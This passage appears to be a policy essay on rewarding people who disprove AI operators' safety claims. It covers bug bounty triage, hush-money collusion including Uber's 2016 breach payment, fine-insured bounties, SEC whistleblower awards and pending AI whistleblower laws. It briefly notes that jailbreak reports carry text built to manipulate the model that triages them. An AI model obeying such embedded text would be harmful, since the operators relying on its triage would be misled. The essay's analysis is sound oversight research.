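GPT-5 was much better at screening reports about leaked information when the researchers gave it examples. With up to three similar past reports, and reviewers' reasons for any rejections, it caught 86% of invalid reports, up from 29%, and wrongly rejected 11% of valid ones. Adding each company's list of eligible systems made the results worse.

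About 86% of the reports in the full collection were valid, a far higher share than in a flooded queue. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 5% are real, as at curl in 2025. If the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5 alone would leave people about 730 reports to read. GPT-5 with the examples would leave about 180, including 45 real ones, and would discard the other five real reports. Newer models probably do better, but there is still a trade-off between reading fewer reports and losing real ones.

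The model did poorly on reports whose evidence was in a screenshot or video. A system that learns from past rejections may also reject a report of a new kind of failure because it resembles nothing the operator has accepted before. AI operators have the further difficulty that jailbreak reports contain text designed to manipulate a model, and the triage model has to read it.

A deposit might work better for appeals than for initial reports. The operator could let everyone file for free, have a model sort the reports, and offer human review of any rejected report for a refundable $50. Most people who had sent in unchecked output would give up at that point, but a finder who had reproduced the fault would have good reason to pay.

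## Who pays, who judges, and how finders and companies can collude

In most bounty programs, the company whose safety claim is in doubt writes the rules, judges the reports and pays for those it accepts. *HackerOne Process*, from the software company GitLab, describes a typical arrangement. HackerOne's staff check each report first, but GitLab reviews their work, decides whether the report is out of scope or a duplicate, and sets its severity. The reward normally depends on that severity.

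When an AI operator accepts a report, it may have to admit that a safety claim was false as well as pay the reward. It can avoid the admission by leaving embarrassing failures out of scope, rating a serious failure as minor, or delaying until the finder gives up. It can also pay in full on the condition that the finder stays silent. Each of these decisions can have an innocent explanation, such as the danger of publishing a biology jailbreak, but someone who sees only the decision can't tell whether the operator had one.

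### What bounty hunters complain about

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked people who look for software bugs what they like and dislike about the work. They had 56 people list what mattered to them, reduced the answers to 54 factors, asked 159 people to rate those factors, and interviewed 24.

Each factor has a score, and the chance that a finder rates one problem as worse than another is the first problem's score divided by the sum of the two. Slow or missing replies scored highest among the problems, at 0.130, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a lowered severity, at 0.120. Duplicates scored 0.078 and legal threats 0.028. A finder would therefore rate slow or missing replies as worse than legal threats about 82% of the time (0.130 ÷ 0.158).

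Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's verdict on a bug. Eight said managers misunderstood reports. Five suspected companies of tricking finders to avoid paying. One of the five described a company that asks for more information, fixes the bug and then stops answering, and said the "severity gets lowered, and you get lower rewards than you expected".

These accounts come only from finders, who might not be able to tell an honest downgrade from a dishonest one. Six interviewees conceded that finders' reports are sometimes unclear, and one admitted sometimes forgetting to read the whole scope. But finders' mistrust does damage even when it is mistaken. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible bug if they expected an argument over scope, and another said that exploiting bugs becomes more tempting after a frustrating dispute.

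Finders can ask the platform that hosts a bounty to mediate, but the platform generally can't overrule the company. Eight interviewees viewed mediation negatively and five viewed it positively. Four thought platforms favour the companies because the companies pay them.

### The price of silence

The finder may also be content to keep a failure hidden. Let *R* be the reward for disclosing it and *L* the operator's loss if it becomes public. Both sides gain from a secret deal whenever:

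> R < private payment < L

Suppose a public body offers $25,000 for proof that a chatbot's biology filter fails, and publishing that proof would cost the operator $2 million in penalties and lost customers. If the operator pays the finder $300,000 to stay silent, the finder makes $275,000 more than the reward and the operator saves $1.7 million, while everyone else continues to rely on a false claim.

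The deal is harder to make if several people have the proof, because the operator gains nothing unless all of them keep quiet. If the reward is $250,000 and eight people have the proof, matching the reward for each of them costs the operator $2 million, as much as publication would. With a $25,000 reward, it would take 80 people to make silence that expensive. In practice, fewer people would probably be enough. Once all but one have taken the money, the last can demand almost $2 million, because the operator would still lose that much if the proof were published.

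The operator also risks someone else finding the failure later. If ten others each have an independent 20% chance of finding and publishing it, the chance that none of them does is about 11%. The first finder's silence is then worth only about $215,000 to the operator, which could easily outbid a $25,000 reward but would lose money by outbidding a $250,000 one. An operator about to raise money from investors might still pay more, because even three months of silence would be valuable.

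Finders who all use the same AI tools search a narrower range of failures, but their silence is harder for a company to buy, because the others will probably soon find whatever one of them has found. Repairing a failure quickly protects users from then on, but it makes the finder's silence more valuable to the company, because later finders can no longer reproduce the failure and show that the earlier claim was false.

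### Uber's $100,000 bounty

In 2014 a hacker found a key to the ride-hailing company Uber's data in public code on GitHub, and used it to download the personal information of about 50,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began investigating Uber's data security and what the company had said about it. In May 2015 the FTC asked for details of any other unauthorised access. Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, had become Uber's chief security officer the month before. He testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016.

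Ten days later, hackers emailed Sullivan that they had stolen Uber's data and wanted a large payment. They had got in much as the earlier hacker had, with keys found in Uber's code on GitHub. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, they had taken records on about 57 million users, along with 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

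According to court rulings in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Craig Clark, one of Uber's lawyers, testified that Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" The programme normally paid at most $10,000, but Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin. They signed a non-disclosure agreement promising that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark pointed out that this was untrue, and Sullivan told him the wording would stay. In return, Uber promised not to take legal action. The hackers first signed under false names. After Uber identified them in January 2017, it made them sign again under their real names.

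Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement, but did not tell Uber's general counsel or the FTC. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in the autumn of 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded no data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan, and disclosed the breach that November.

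The secrecy hurt at least one other company. After Uber paid the hackers, they broke into Lynda.com, an online course website, and tried to extort money from it too.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

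Sullivan appealed. The defence's *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) presented the payment as Uber's way of resolving a security incident through its bounty programme. At the hearing, Sullivan's lawyer argued that Uber could change the programme's terms whenever it liked, and Judge Ana de Alba asked when a bounty turns into "unauthorized hush money", according to Courthouse News.

The appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025. It ruled that access to a computer is authorised or not at the moment it happens, so an agreement signed afterwards could not make the break-in legal. This rule also protects honest finders. The court reasoned that if a company could grant permission retroactively, it could also withdraw it retroactively and turn lawful research into a crime. The court did not decide whether a bounty can authorise such access in advance. Sullivan's last appeal failed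 on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court refused his petition (*Order List*, 2026).

The payment fits the inequality, since Uber paid ten times its usual maximum and evidently thought publication would cost more. But the hackers were extortionists who held stolen data, and both convictions depended on circumstances that many secret deals would lack. If no agency is investigating and nobody has committed a felony, an operator that pays an honest finder to keep quiet about a broken filter might commit neither of Sullivan's crimes. It could still break a law such as SB 53 if it kept making a claim it knew was false, but an authority would have to learn of the deal before it could enforce the law.

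Uber also needed its own staff to keep quiet. The team that handled the breach kept a log, in which someone noted that Sullivan had just testified on the same topic. Prosecutors later used the log at the trial.

### Employees who sell or plant faults

Sometimes the operator is the victim of collusion. In 2022 a HackerOne employee used confidential reports on the company's platform to claim bounties for bugs that other people had found. The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June, according to The Stack (2022), and sent copies to seven HackerOne customers under the alias "rzlr", according to TechTarget.

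Researchers often report the same flaw independently, so a copied report doesn't look unusual. PortSwigger's *HackerOne employee stole data from bug bounty reports for financial gain* recounts that HackerOne learned of the scheme only because one customer doubted that a duplicate report was a coincidence. HackerOne soon cut off the employee's access. A thief at an AI company might be harder to catch, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. A member of the triage team could pass an incoming jailbreak to a friend, who could sell it to another company that had never seen it.

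An engineer could also create a fault, or leave one in place, and have a friend report it. If *d* is the chance of getting caught, *R* the reward the two would share and *P* what they would lose if caught, the fraud pays on average when:

> d < R ÷ (R + P)

If the reward is $50,000 and getting caught would cost the pair $200,000 in lost earnings and legal bills, the fraud is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Raising the reward to $250,000, to make buying silence too expensive for the operator, would raise that threshold to 56%. An operator that offers large rewards therefore needs strong internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve every change to a filter. It also has to guard any list of planted faults, because anyone who sees it could claim a reward for each entry.

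### Limiting the operator's control

An outside adjudicator can stop an operator from rejecting valid reports if the operator can't replace an adjudicator who rules against it. The operator could put a year's reward money into a fund in advance and agree to leave any remainder there for the next year. Rejecting a report would then save it no money in the short run, but it would still have reason to fear the publicity. Outside judging takes longer. In the dispute over curl's trivial bug, MITRE needed about four months to agree with the project.

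A disclosure deadline lets finders publish after a fixed time, say 90 days, even if the operator hasn't answered. This limits how long an operator can stall, but a finder who has taken a secret payment will let the date pass without publishing. The deadline would be much stronger if finders had to file each report with an outside body that publishes it automatically. Finders couldn't stop publication after filing, so any secret deal would have to come before then. For a biology jailbreak, the outside body could publish that the filter failed but keep the method secret.

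The essay on OpenAI's safety bounty proposed a public record of rejected reports, which would help expose unfair judging. For each report, it could list the date, the severity the finder claimed, the severity the operator assigned, and the reason for any rejection. Ten of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed already read published reports to evaluate a bounty before they work on it. If one company downgraded 60% of its reports and its competitors only 20%, finders could go elsewhere, and a regulator could ask for an explanation. Companies could also add the finder of a duplicate to the original report, which four interviewees said reassures them that the company isn't lying. But the record would not reveal hush money, because a finder paid to stay silent never files a report.

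Pooled funding makes it less profitable for an operator to have a claim rejected. If ten operators share the cost of a bounty equally, the one whose model failed saves only $5,000 when a $50,000 claim is rejected. It would still suffer most of the bad publicity, so it might pay the finder privately to avoid it. A pool can also have other problems, as the Internet Bug Bounty did when reports came in faster than bugs could be fixed.

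### Proposals for independent AI bounties

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues recommended that AI developers try bounties for safety and bias. Because the recommendation was addressed to developers, it did not remove the conflict of interest. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful and discriminatory AI, examined how security bounties could be adapted to such harms in *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022).

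Levermore proposed a more independent scheme in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. A third party would define which model abilities count as dangerous and pay people who got a model to display them. Levermore expected a trial to take about four months of staff time and cost up to $500,000. Companies could also run their own contests with a panel of judges, or invite trusted people to test internal systems.

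According to Levermore's summary, *AI Safety Bounties*, ordinary bug bounties attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money. OpenAI's Kaggle contest and Gray Swan's two contests in 2025 each drew about one per $85, so $100,000 in prizes might attract between 1,200 and 2,000 people. Levermore was less sure that AI safety bounties would stay worthwhile as models improved, because participants might cause an accident or spread dangerous knowledge.

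A draft by Breslav (2023) would have made the bounty proportional to the cost of training the model. The aim was to support many competing businesses that test models before release. Larger models would then attract more testing, although training cost is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do.

*Jack Titus on safety flaws* (2024) suggested that Congress pay AI safety researchers for the vulnerabilities they find and give them legal protection. An independent bounty would need both, because an outside fund can't give finders permission to attack an operator's system.

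AI companies have since set up bounties, but they mostly judge the reports and pay the rewards themselves. The more independent efforts are narrower. Mozilla's 0DIN buys jailbreaks of any company's models, and the Singaporean government has held contests on cultural bias. Neither is a standing public fund that pays whoever disproves an operator's safety claim.

### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed paying finders out of the wrongdoer's insurance. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* presents the idea as a reform of all criminal law. It would change how society detects, prosecutes and punishes crimes, but not which acts are crimes or how courts judge an accusation. For false safety claims, it could work like this:

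1. The legislature sets a fine for false safety claims, and a bounty for whoever proves one.
2. Every operator must have insurance that covers the fine.
3. The operator and its insurer agree on the premium, on what the insurer may inspect, and on what happens to the operator after a violation.
4. A bounty hunter gathers evidence and brings the case to court.
5. If the court finds a violation, the insurer pays the fine and the bounty hunter receives the bounty in cash.

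Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* sets the fine by dividing the harm from one more violation by the chance of catching it, then adding the cost of enforcement. If a false claim does $2 million of harm and bounty hunters catch a quarter of such claims, the fine is $8 million plus that cost. On average, the operator then pays about as much as the harm it causes. His *Self-Set Legal Liability* explains that the fine determines how hard people and their insurers try to prevent harm, and the bounty determines how hard hunters look for it.

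The insurer has a reason to check the operator's claims before anything goes wrong. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone proves an $8 million violation, the insurer has to charge at least $800,000 a year. If an audit of the filters would cut that chance to 2%, the minimum premium would fall to $160,000, so the audit is worth up to $640,000 a year.

#### Secret deals under the scheme

An operator that faces an $8 million fine might pay a bounty hunter to keep quiet. If the bounty is $1 million, any payment between $1 million and $8 million leaves both better off. In *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers*, Hanson proposes keeping the bounty close to the fine. With a bounty of $7.5 million, the operator would have to pay at least that much for silence, so a secret deal would cost it almost as much as a conviction. According to Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured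 Bounties*, William Landes and Richard Posner had studied blackmail in similar terms, where the price of silence can rise to whatever the offender would pay to escape the penalty.

This works better for deterring theft than for correcting false safety claims. Paying $7.5 million in hush money deters a thief about as well as paying a fine, but an operator's customers also need to know that the filter failed. If that news would cost the operator $5 million in lost business on top of the fine, it would pay up to $13 million for silence, and it could offer the finder far more than a bounty set just below the fine.

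If the bounty equals the whole fine, an operator that breaks the rules can report itself and get the money back, as *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* points out. Insurance makes this worse, because a friend of the operator could collect a bounty paid by the insurer. Insurers could respond by making the operator pay part of each fine and refusing to cover violations it arranged.

#### Applying it to AI

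*Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* would use the scheme to slow down AI development itself, an idea its author calls "hare-brained". In its example, Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who advances AI and gives the money to whoever turned them in. Each additional colleague could report them for the reward, and insurers could charge more to people who buy a lot of AI chips.

The website Extinction Bounties sets out a similar plan for reckless AI development, with fines far above $1,000. Insurers are central to the plan because few start-ups could set aside tens of millions of dollars to cover a fine. The site's essay *The Catches* lists collusion, false tips and chilling effects as the main dangers.

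To disprove a false tip, an operator might have to reveal its logs to show that a jailbreak never worked. Hanson considers the broader worry that bounty hunters would behave worse than police. He argues that bounty hunters would readily investigate one another for money, whereas police officers tend to protect their colleagues. Such investigations might expose some fabricated evidence, but only after the accused operator had paid for a defence.

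Insurers may also prefer not to know about a client's violations, because they lose money when a court convicts the client. They might reward operators for deleting the logs that would prove a violation, so the law would have to specify which records an operator must keep.

The formula works poorly for very large harms. If a failure could do $1 billion of damage and the chance of catching the violation beforehand were 10%, the fine would be $10 billion, more than many insurers could pay. By comparison, SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

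Fines could also discourage operators from making specific safety claims. An operator that risks an $8 million fine for claiming a 1% failure rate can avoid it by claiming only that it takes safety seriously. A fine for false claims would therefore need an accompanying rule requiring operators to publish claims that somebody could disprove.

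## Awards for whistleblowers

Under a whistleblower award programme, a public authority rather than the operator judges the report and pays for it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, runs the best-known programme. Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis.

### How the SEC pays for information

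An award takes four steps:

1. Someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information about a breach of securities law. The information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and they must come forward before the authorities ask them about it. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous files through a lawyer, and tells the SEC their name only before it pays them.
2. The SEC investigates and brings a case. If the penalties exceed $1 million, it posts a notice, and people who think they helped have 90 days to claim an award.
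3. SEC staff recommend whether to pay each claimant, and the Commission decides.
4. Successful claimants share between 10% and 30% of the money that the SEC collects.

The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund that it fills with penalties, so investors who lost money don't pay for the awards. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who won an award after explaining complicated transactions to investigators and identifying witnesses. The whistleblower received no money because the SEC had not collected any from the defendants by then.

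The SEC normally pays the full 30% if that is at most $5 million, which means it collected no more than about $16.7 million. For larger cases it weighs how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It may also pay more to someone who first used their company's internal reporting system. It pays less to people who waited unreasonably long, took part in the wrongdoing or interfered with internal reporting.

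### Why the awards fell

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people by mid-2025. The annual totals vary widely. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives $600 million for fiscal year 2023, nearly half of it from a single award of $279 million. Figures for the next three years appear below, with those for 2024 from Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers* and those for 2026 from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

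| Fiscal year | Total awards | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The average award shrank by about three quarters in 2025, although the number of people who won awards did not fall. The fund still held $318 million at the end of that year, so the SEC had not run out of money. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) suggests that the agency was examining claims more strictly. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents employees, points to a 17% cut in the SEC's staff and to new priorities under the Trump administration. A small difference in the number of large cases could also explain much of the drop.

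Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in that quarter of fiscal 2026. By the end of September, however, the SEC had granted awards to 65 people. Future awards may still be smaller, because they depend on penalties. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the money that the SEC won in fiscal 2026 at about $1.1 billion, from 348 enforcement actions, after a continued decline. Even if whistleblowers had prompted all of those actions and earned the maximum share, they would receive about $330 million.

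A bounty hunter can look up the reward before starting work, but an employee who reports to the SEC has to guess how vigorously the agency will pursue such cases several years later, possibly under another president.

### Tips that lead nowhere

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The same two sent about 14,000 in fiscal 2024 and 7,000 in fiscal 2023, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*.

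The possible reward is so large that even a very weak tip can be worth sending. For someone who values their time at $50 an hour, a tip that takes an hour to write pays off on average if its chance of winning an average 2025 award is better than about one in 25,000. The SEC requires senders to declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true to the best of their knowledge, which deters people from making things up but doesn't deter them from sending wild guesses.

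The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards. It barred five people in fiscal 2025 and one the year before. People file these claims after a case succeeds, so the rule does little to reduce the large number of initial tips. The SEC also uses a shortened procedure for weak claims, and issued 198 preliminary decisions that way in 2025.

### Does money bring people forward?

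In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, and the SEC about 7%. In health care, where employees can often bring qui tam suits because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference suggests that awards encourage employees to report fraud, but health care also differs in other ways, such as having detailed billing records that employees can use as evidence.

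*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money. It used rulings by federal appeals courts that made qui tam rewards easier or harder to obtain in some parts of the country. When expected rewards rose, people filed more suits, the government investigated them for longer, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted worthless accusations, that share should have fallen.

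Rewards may also prevent fraud by making managers fear that their staff will report them. Berger and Lee (2022) tested this in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Their comparison group was companies that had already faced whistleblower rewards under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. The new federal awards changed less for these companies. Berger and Lee estimated that the awards reduced accounting fraud at the other companies by 12% to 22%. Dodd-Frank changed many other rules at the same time, and the comparison removes their influence only if they affected both groups equally.

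#### Money and conscience

A reward might discourage people who would have reported out of duty but don't want to look greedy. In a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found that rewards made participants considerably more likely to report a manager's fraud and did not substantially weaken their other motives. In an earlier study, *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel gave hypothetical cases to more than 2,000 employees and found a possible exception. When people already felt a strong duty to report, a reward could be unnecessary, and a small one could even be counterproductive.

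A later review by Wallmeier (2023) found that rewards generally increase reporting in experiments, but that the evidence conflicts on whether they displace moral motives. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites this review and concludes that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks. That seems right for fraud, but no one has tested it on safety claims about AI, where an employee who knows that a biology filter has failed may feel a much stronger duty to report than one who sees inflated invoices.

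### Thirty whistleblowers

To learn what motivates real whistleblowers, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each one. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Many results are ranges because the records are incomplete.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and at least a third had a grudge. Financial motives played a part in 27% of cases, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, is the only one who might have acted for money alone.

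Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, and 43–57% suffered damage to their careers. Four people received death threats. About half first raised the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it to someone outside.

The sample leaves out people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, who matter most for judging rewards because money might have changed their minds. It also contains only successful whistleblowers, mostly famous ones. Someone who collects an anonymous award and never speaks about it is unlikely to enter a public list, so the finding that only 13% sought anonymity is probably a poor guide to whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker acknowledge these biases and tried to reduce them by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent, but they had little information about such people.

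Research by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) gives some support to the idea that whistleblowers act from moral motives. They studied 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had filed qui tam suits. The whistleblowers stood to gain a great deal of money, yet named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Half reported health problems caused by stress. All 26 had filed suits, though, so their answers can't show how many would have filed without the prospect of payment.

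### The Hyundai engineer

Most SEC cases concern money. The largest award for a product-safety report went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai. In 2016 Kim gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, internal documents about engines that could fail or catch fire. Hyundai dismissed Kim that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets.

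In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties for recalling 1.6 million vehicles too slowly. The companies paid $81 million in cash. They were to spend part of the rest on safety measures, and owed the remainder only if they failed to meet certain conditions. In November 2021 NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million, about 30% of the cash payment.

Unlike outsiders, Kim could show what the company knew about the failures and when. But the award came five years after Kim's report, and it was large only because the penalty was large.

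### How awards can backfire

If penalties grow with the harm, an employee may be tempted to let the harm continue. Suppose a company would owe $10 million today and $20 million in a year. At the maximum award of 30%, the employee would earn $3 million by reporting now and $6 million by waiting. If the SEC punished the delay by cutting the award to the minimum of 10%, the employee would get only $2 million by waiting. Because the maximum is three times the minimum, the SEC can make waiting unprofitable until the penalty has tripled.

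The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025. To penalize delay, it has to find out when the whistleblower first knew of the problem, which may be hard. Whistleblowers also have a reason to hurry if a colleague might report first. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the problem.

#### Going straight to the authorities

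Awards can also lead employees to bypass their company's own reporting system. This matters for AI because an operator that hears about a disconnected filter might repair it within hours, while an investigation could take years.

Under the SEC's rules, employees can report internally first without losing their place to later informants. If they go to the SEC within 120 days, it treats them as having reported on the date they reported internally. But Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation gives them a reason to go straight to the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so someone who tells only their manager has to rely on other laws.

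The Department of Justice started its own pilot programme in 2024, which uses seized assets to pay for information about certain corporate crimes. Debevoise notes that the programme pays only for information prosecutors don't already have. A company can expect more lenient treatment if it reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint, so the employee and the company may each try to report first. For a failure in an AI safeguard, this is better than neither of them reporting it, provided the operator doesn't delay the repair while its lawyers prepare the report.

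#### False accusations

In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2021), Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo modelled employees who might invent an accusation to earn a reward. They found that larger rewards require both tougher penalties for lying and courts that make few mistakes.

Suppose an award is worth $3 million and an invented accusation has a 2% chance of succeeding. The lie is worth $60,000 on average. If the authorities punish a quarter of the liars who fail, the penalty has to exceed about $245,000 to make lying unprofitable. Honest employees may fear that penalty too, especially if a court could mistake a true accusation for a false one. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that rewards are unsuitable for countries with unreliable courts, but note that false reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes.

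Beri and Baker also argue that companies lose their reason to obey the law if false accusations often succeed, because they may be fined whatever they do. False tips that an agency discards don't have this effect, even if there are thousands of them, but staff still have to read them. Critics say that the SEC's whistleblower office, with 30 to 50 staff, is already too small. An AI office would need people who can tell whether an incriminating log is real, or rerun the test it supposedly records.

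### Protection without payment

AI whistleblower laws mostly try to reduce the cost of speaking up. None of the main ones offers an award.

California's general whistleblower statute already protects employees who report a violation of any law to the government or to certain people inside the company, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. SB 53 made it illegal for a large AI developer to make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, so the statute protects employees who report one. SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

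Writing before SB 53 became law, Bullock and Arnold gave the example of a company that discovers its new model can plan cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether this was illegal. It may still not violate SB 53, because the damage would be far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

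The EU AI Act's whistleblower protections apply from August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. They extend the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. That directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). In the United States, a whistleblower may wait years for news about a report.

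#### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no later action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft from the same month, has its own section against retaliation. All of these were still proposals in August 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

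Grassley's bill would protect people who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. They would only need to reasonably believe they were right. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, double back pay, and damages. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away.

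The bill protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", a weakness that could matter for reports of degraded safeguards. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an employer could point to any response, however superficial. For example, an operator that opened a repair ticket for a broken filter and then ignored the ticket might argue that it had responded.

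In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin writes that there is no award because Congress usually offers awards only in laws that set standards for a whole industry, and it has passed no such law for AI. Beri and Baker propose a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would pay whistleblowers a share of each penalty. They suggest 10–30%, as at the SEC, or more if the penalties are too small.

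#### Awards through securities law

An employee of an AI company might already earn an SEC award for reporting a false safety claim if the claim also deceived investors. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives the example of a company registered with the SEC that breaks securities law when it markets its technology or seeks investment. The SEC also accepts original analysis by outsiders. A watchdog group that compared an operator's public documents, as the Midas Project did, could in principle qualify, but only if its analysis revealed something new and led to a penalty.

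This route fits safety claims poorly. The SEC would have to show that the false claim mattered to investors, and it would base the penalty on the breach of securities law. A whistleblower who reported a broken filter that endangered the public but not the share price might earn nothing. By March 2026 the SEC under its current chair, Paul Atkins, had charged only one AI-related fraud, according to Debevoise.

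Contracts can also keep employees from receiving awards. In 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to waive any whistleblower compensation and get permission before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency, even if nobody has been silenced. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty, but has since given the rule less attention.

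### A share of a small fine

If California adopted the SEC's percentages for SB 53, a whistleblower could earn at most $300,000 for one violation, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the state also copied the SEC's threshold, the whistleblower would earn nothing, because the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million.

Gitau and colleagues cite a self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, so $300,000 is less than seven months' pay. Between 44% and 57% of that pay is in shares or similar rights, which employees usually receive over several years and can sell only at certain times, so a dismissed employee may lose much more than a salary. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

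For someone who considers only the money, reporting makes sense when:

> chance of an award × size of the award > expected loss from reporting

Suppose an engineer on the median salary believes there is a 50% chance of losing two years' pay, which is an expected loss of $557,000. A guaranteed award of $300,000 would not cover that loss. If the chance of an award is only 20%, the award has to exceed about $2.8 million. If the award is 30% of the penalty, the penalty has to be more than $9 million, which would take at least ten maximum penalties under SB 53.

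A prosecutor might be able to count many violations in one case, but an employee can't rely on that. The penalty itself has to be larger, because raising the employee's share wouldn't be enough. Even the entire $1 million would be too little in this example, and an award larger than the penalty would encourage staged violations. If a law allowed fines of up to 1% of annual revenue, a company that took in $5 billion could owe $50 million, and a 30% award would be $15 million. Gitau and colleagues recommend a 1% maximum for companies that retaliate against whistleblowers, and the same formula could apply to false safety claims.

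Legal protection can also reduce the award needed. If a law cut the engineer's expected loss from $557,000 to $100,000, a 20% chance of an award above $500,000 would be enough to outweigh it. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to state explicitly that compensation includes lost shares, because courts have not settled the question. They also suggest letting whistleblowers receive their remaining shares early, which could reward them without a large fine.

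Beri and Baker warn that a very generous programme, introduced all at once, could make companies more resistant to other rules, such as mandatory audits. They suggest that lawmakers might gradually extend awards to more kinds of violation.

### People the laws may miss

Grassley's bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It may not cover staff of an outside organisation that tests a model before release, because the operator does not employ them. Such a tester might discover that the operator published only the favourable results. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who receives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

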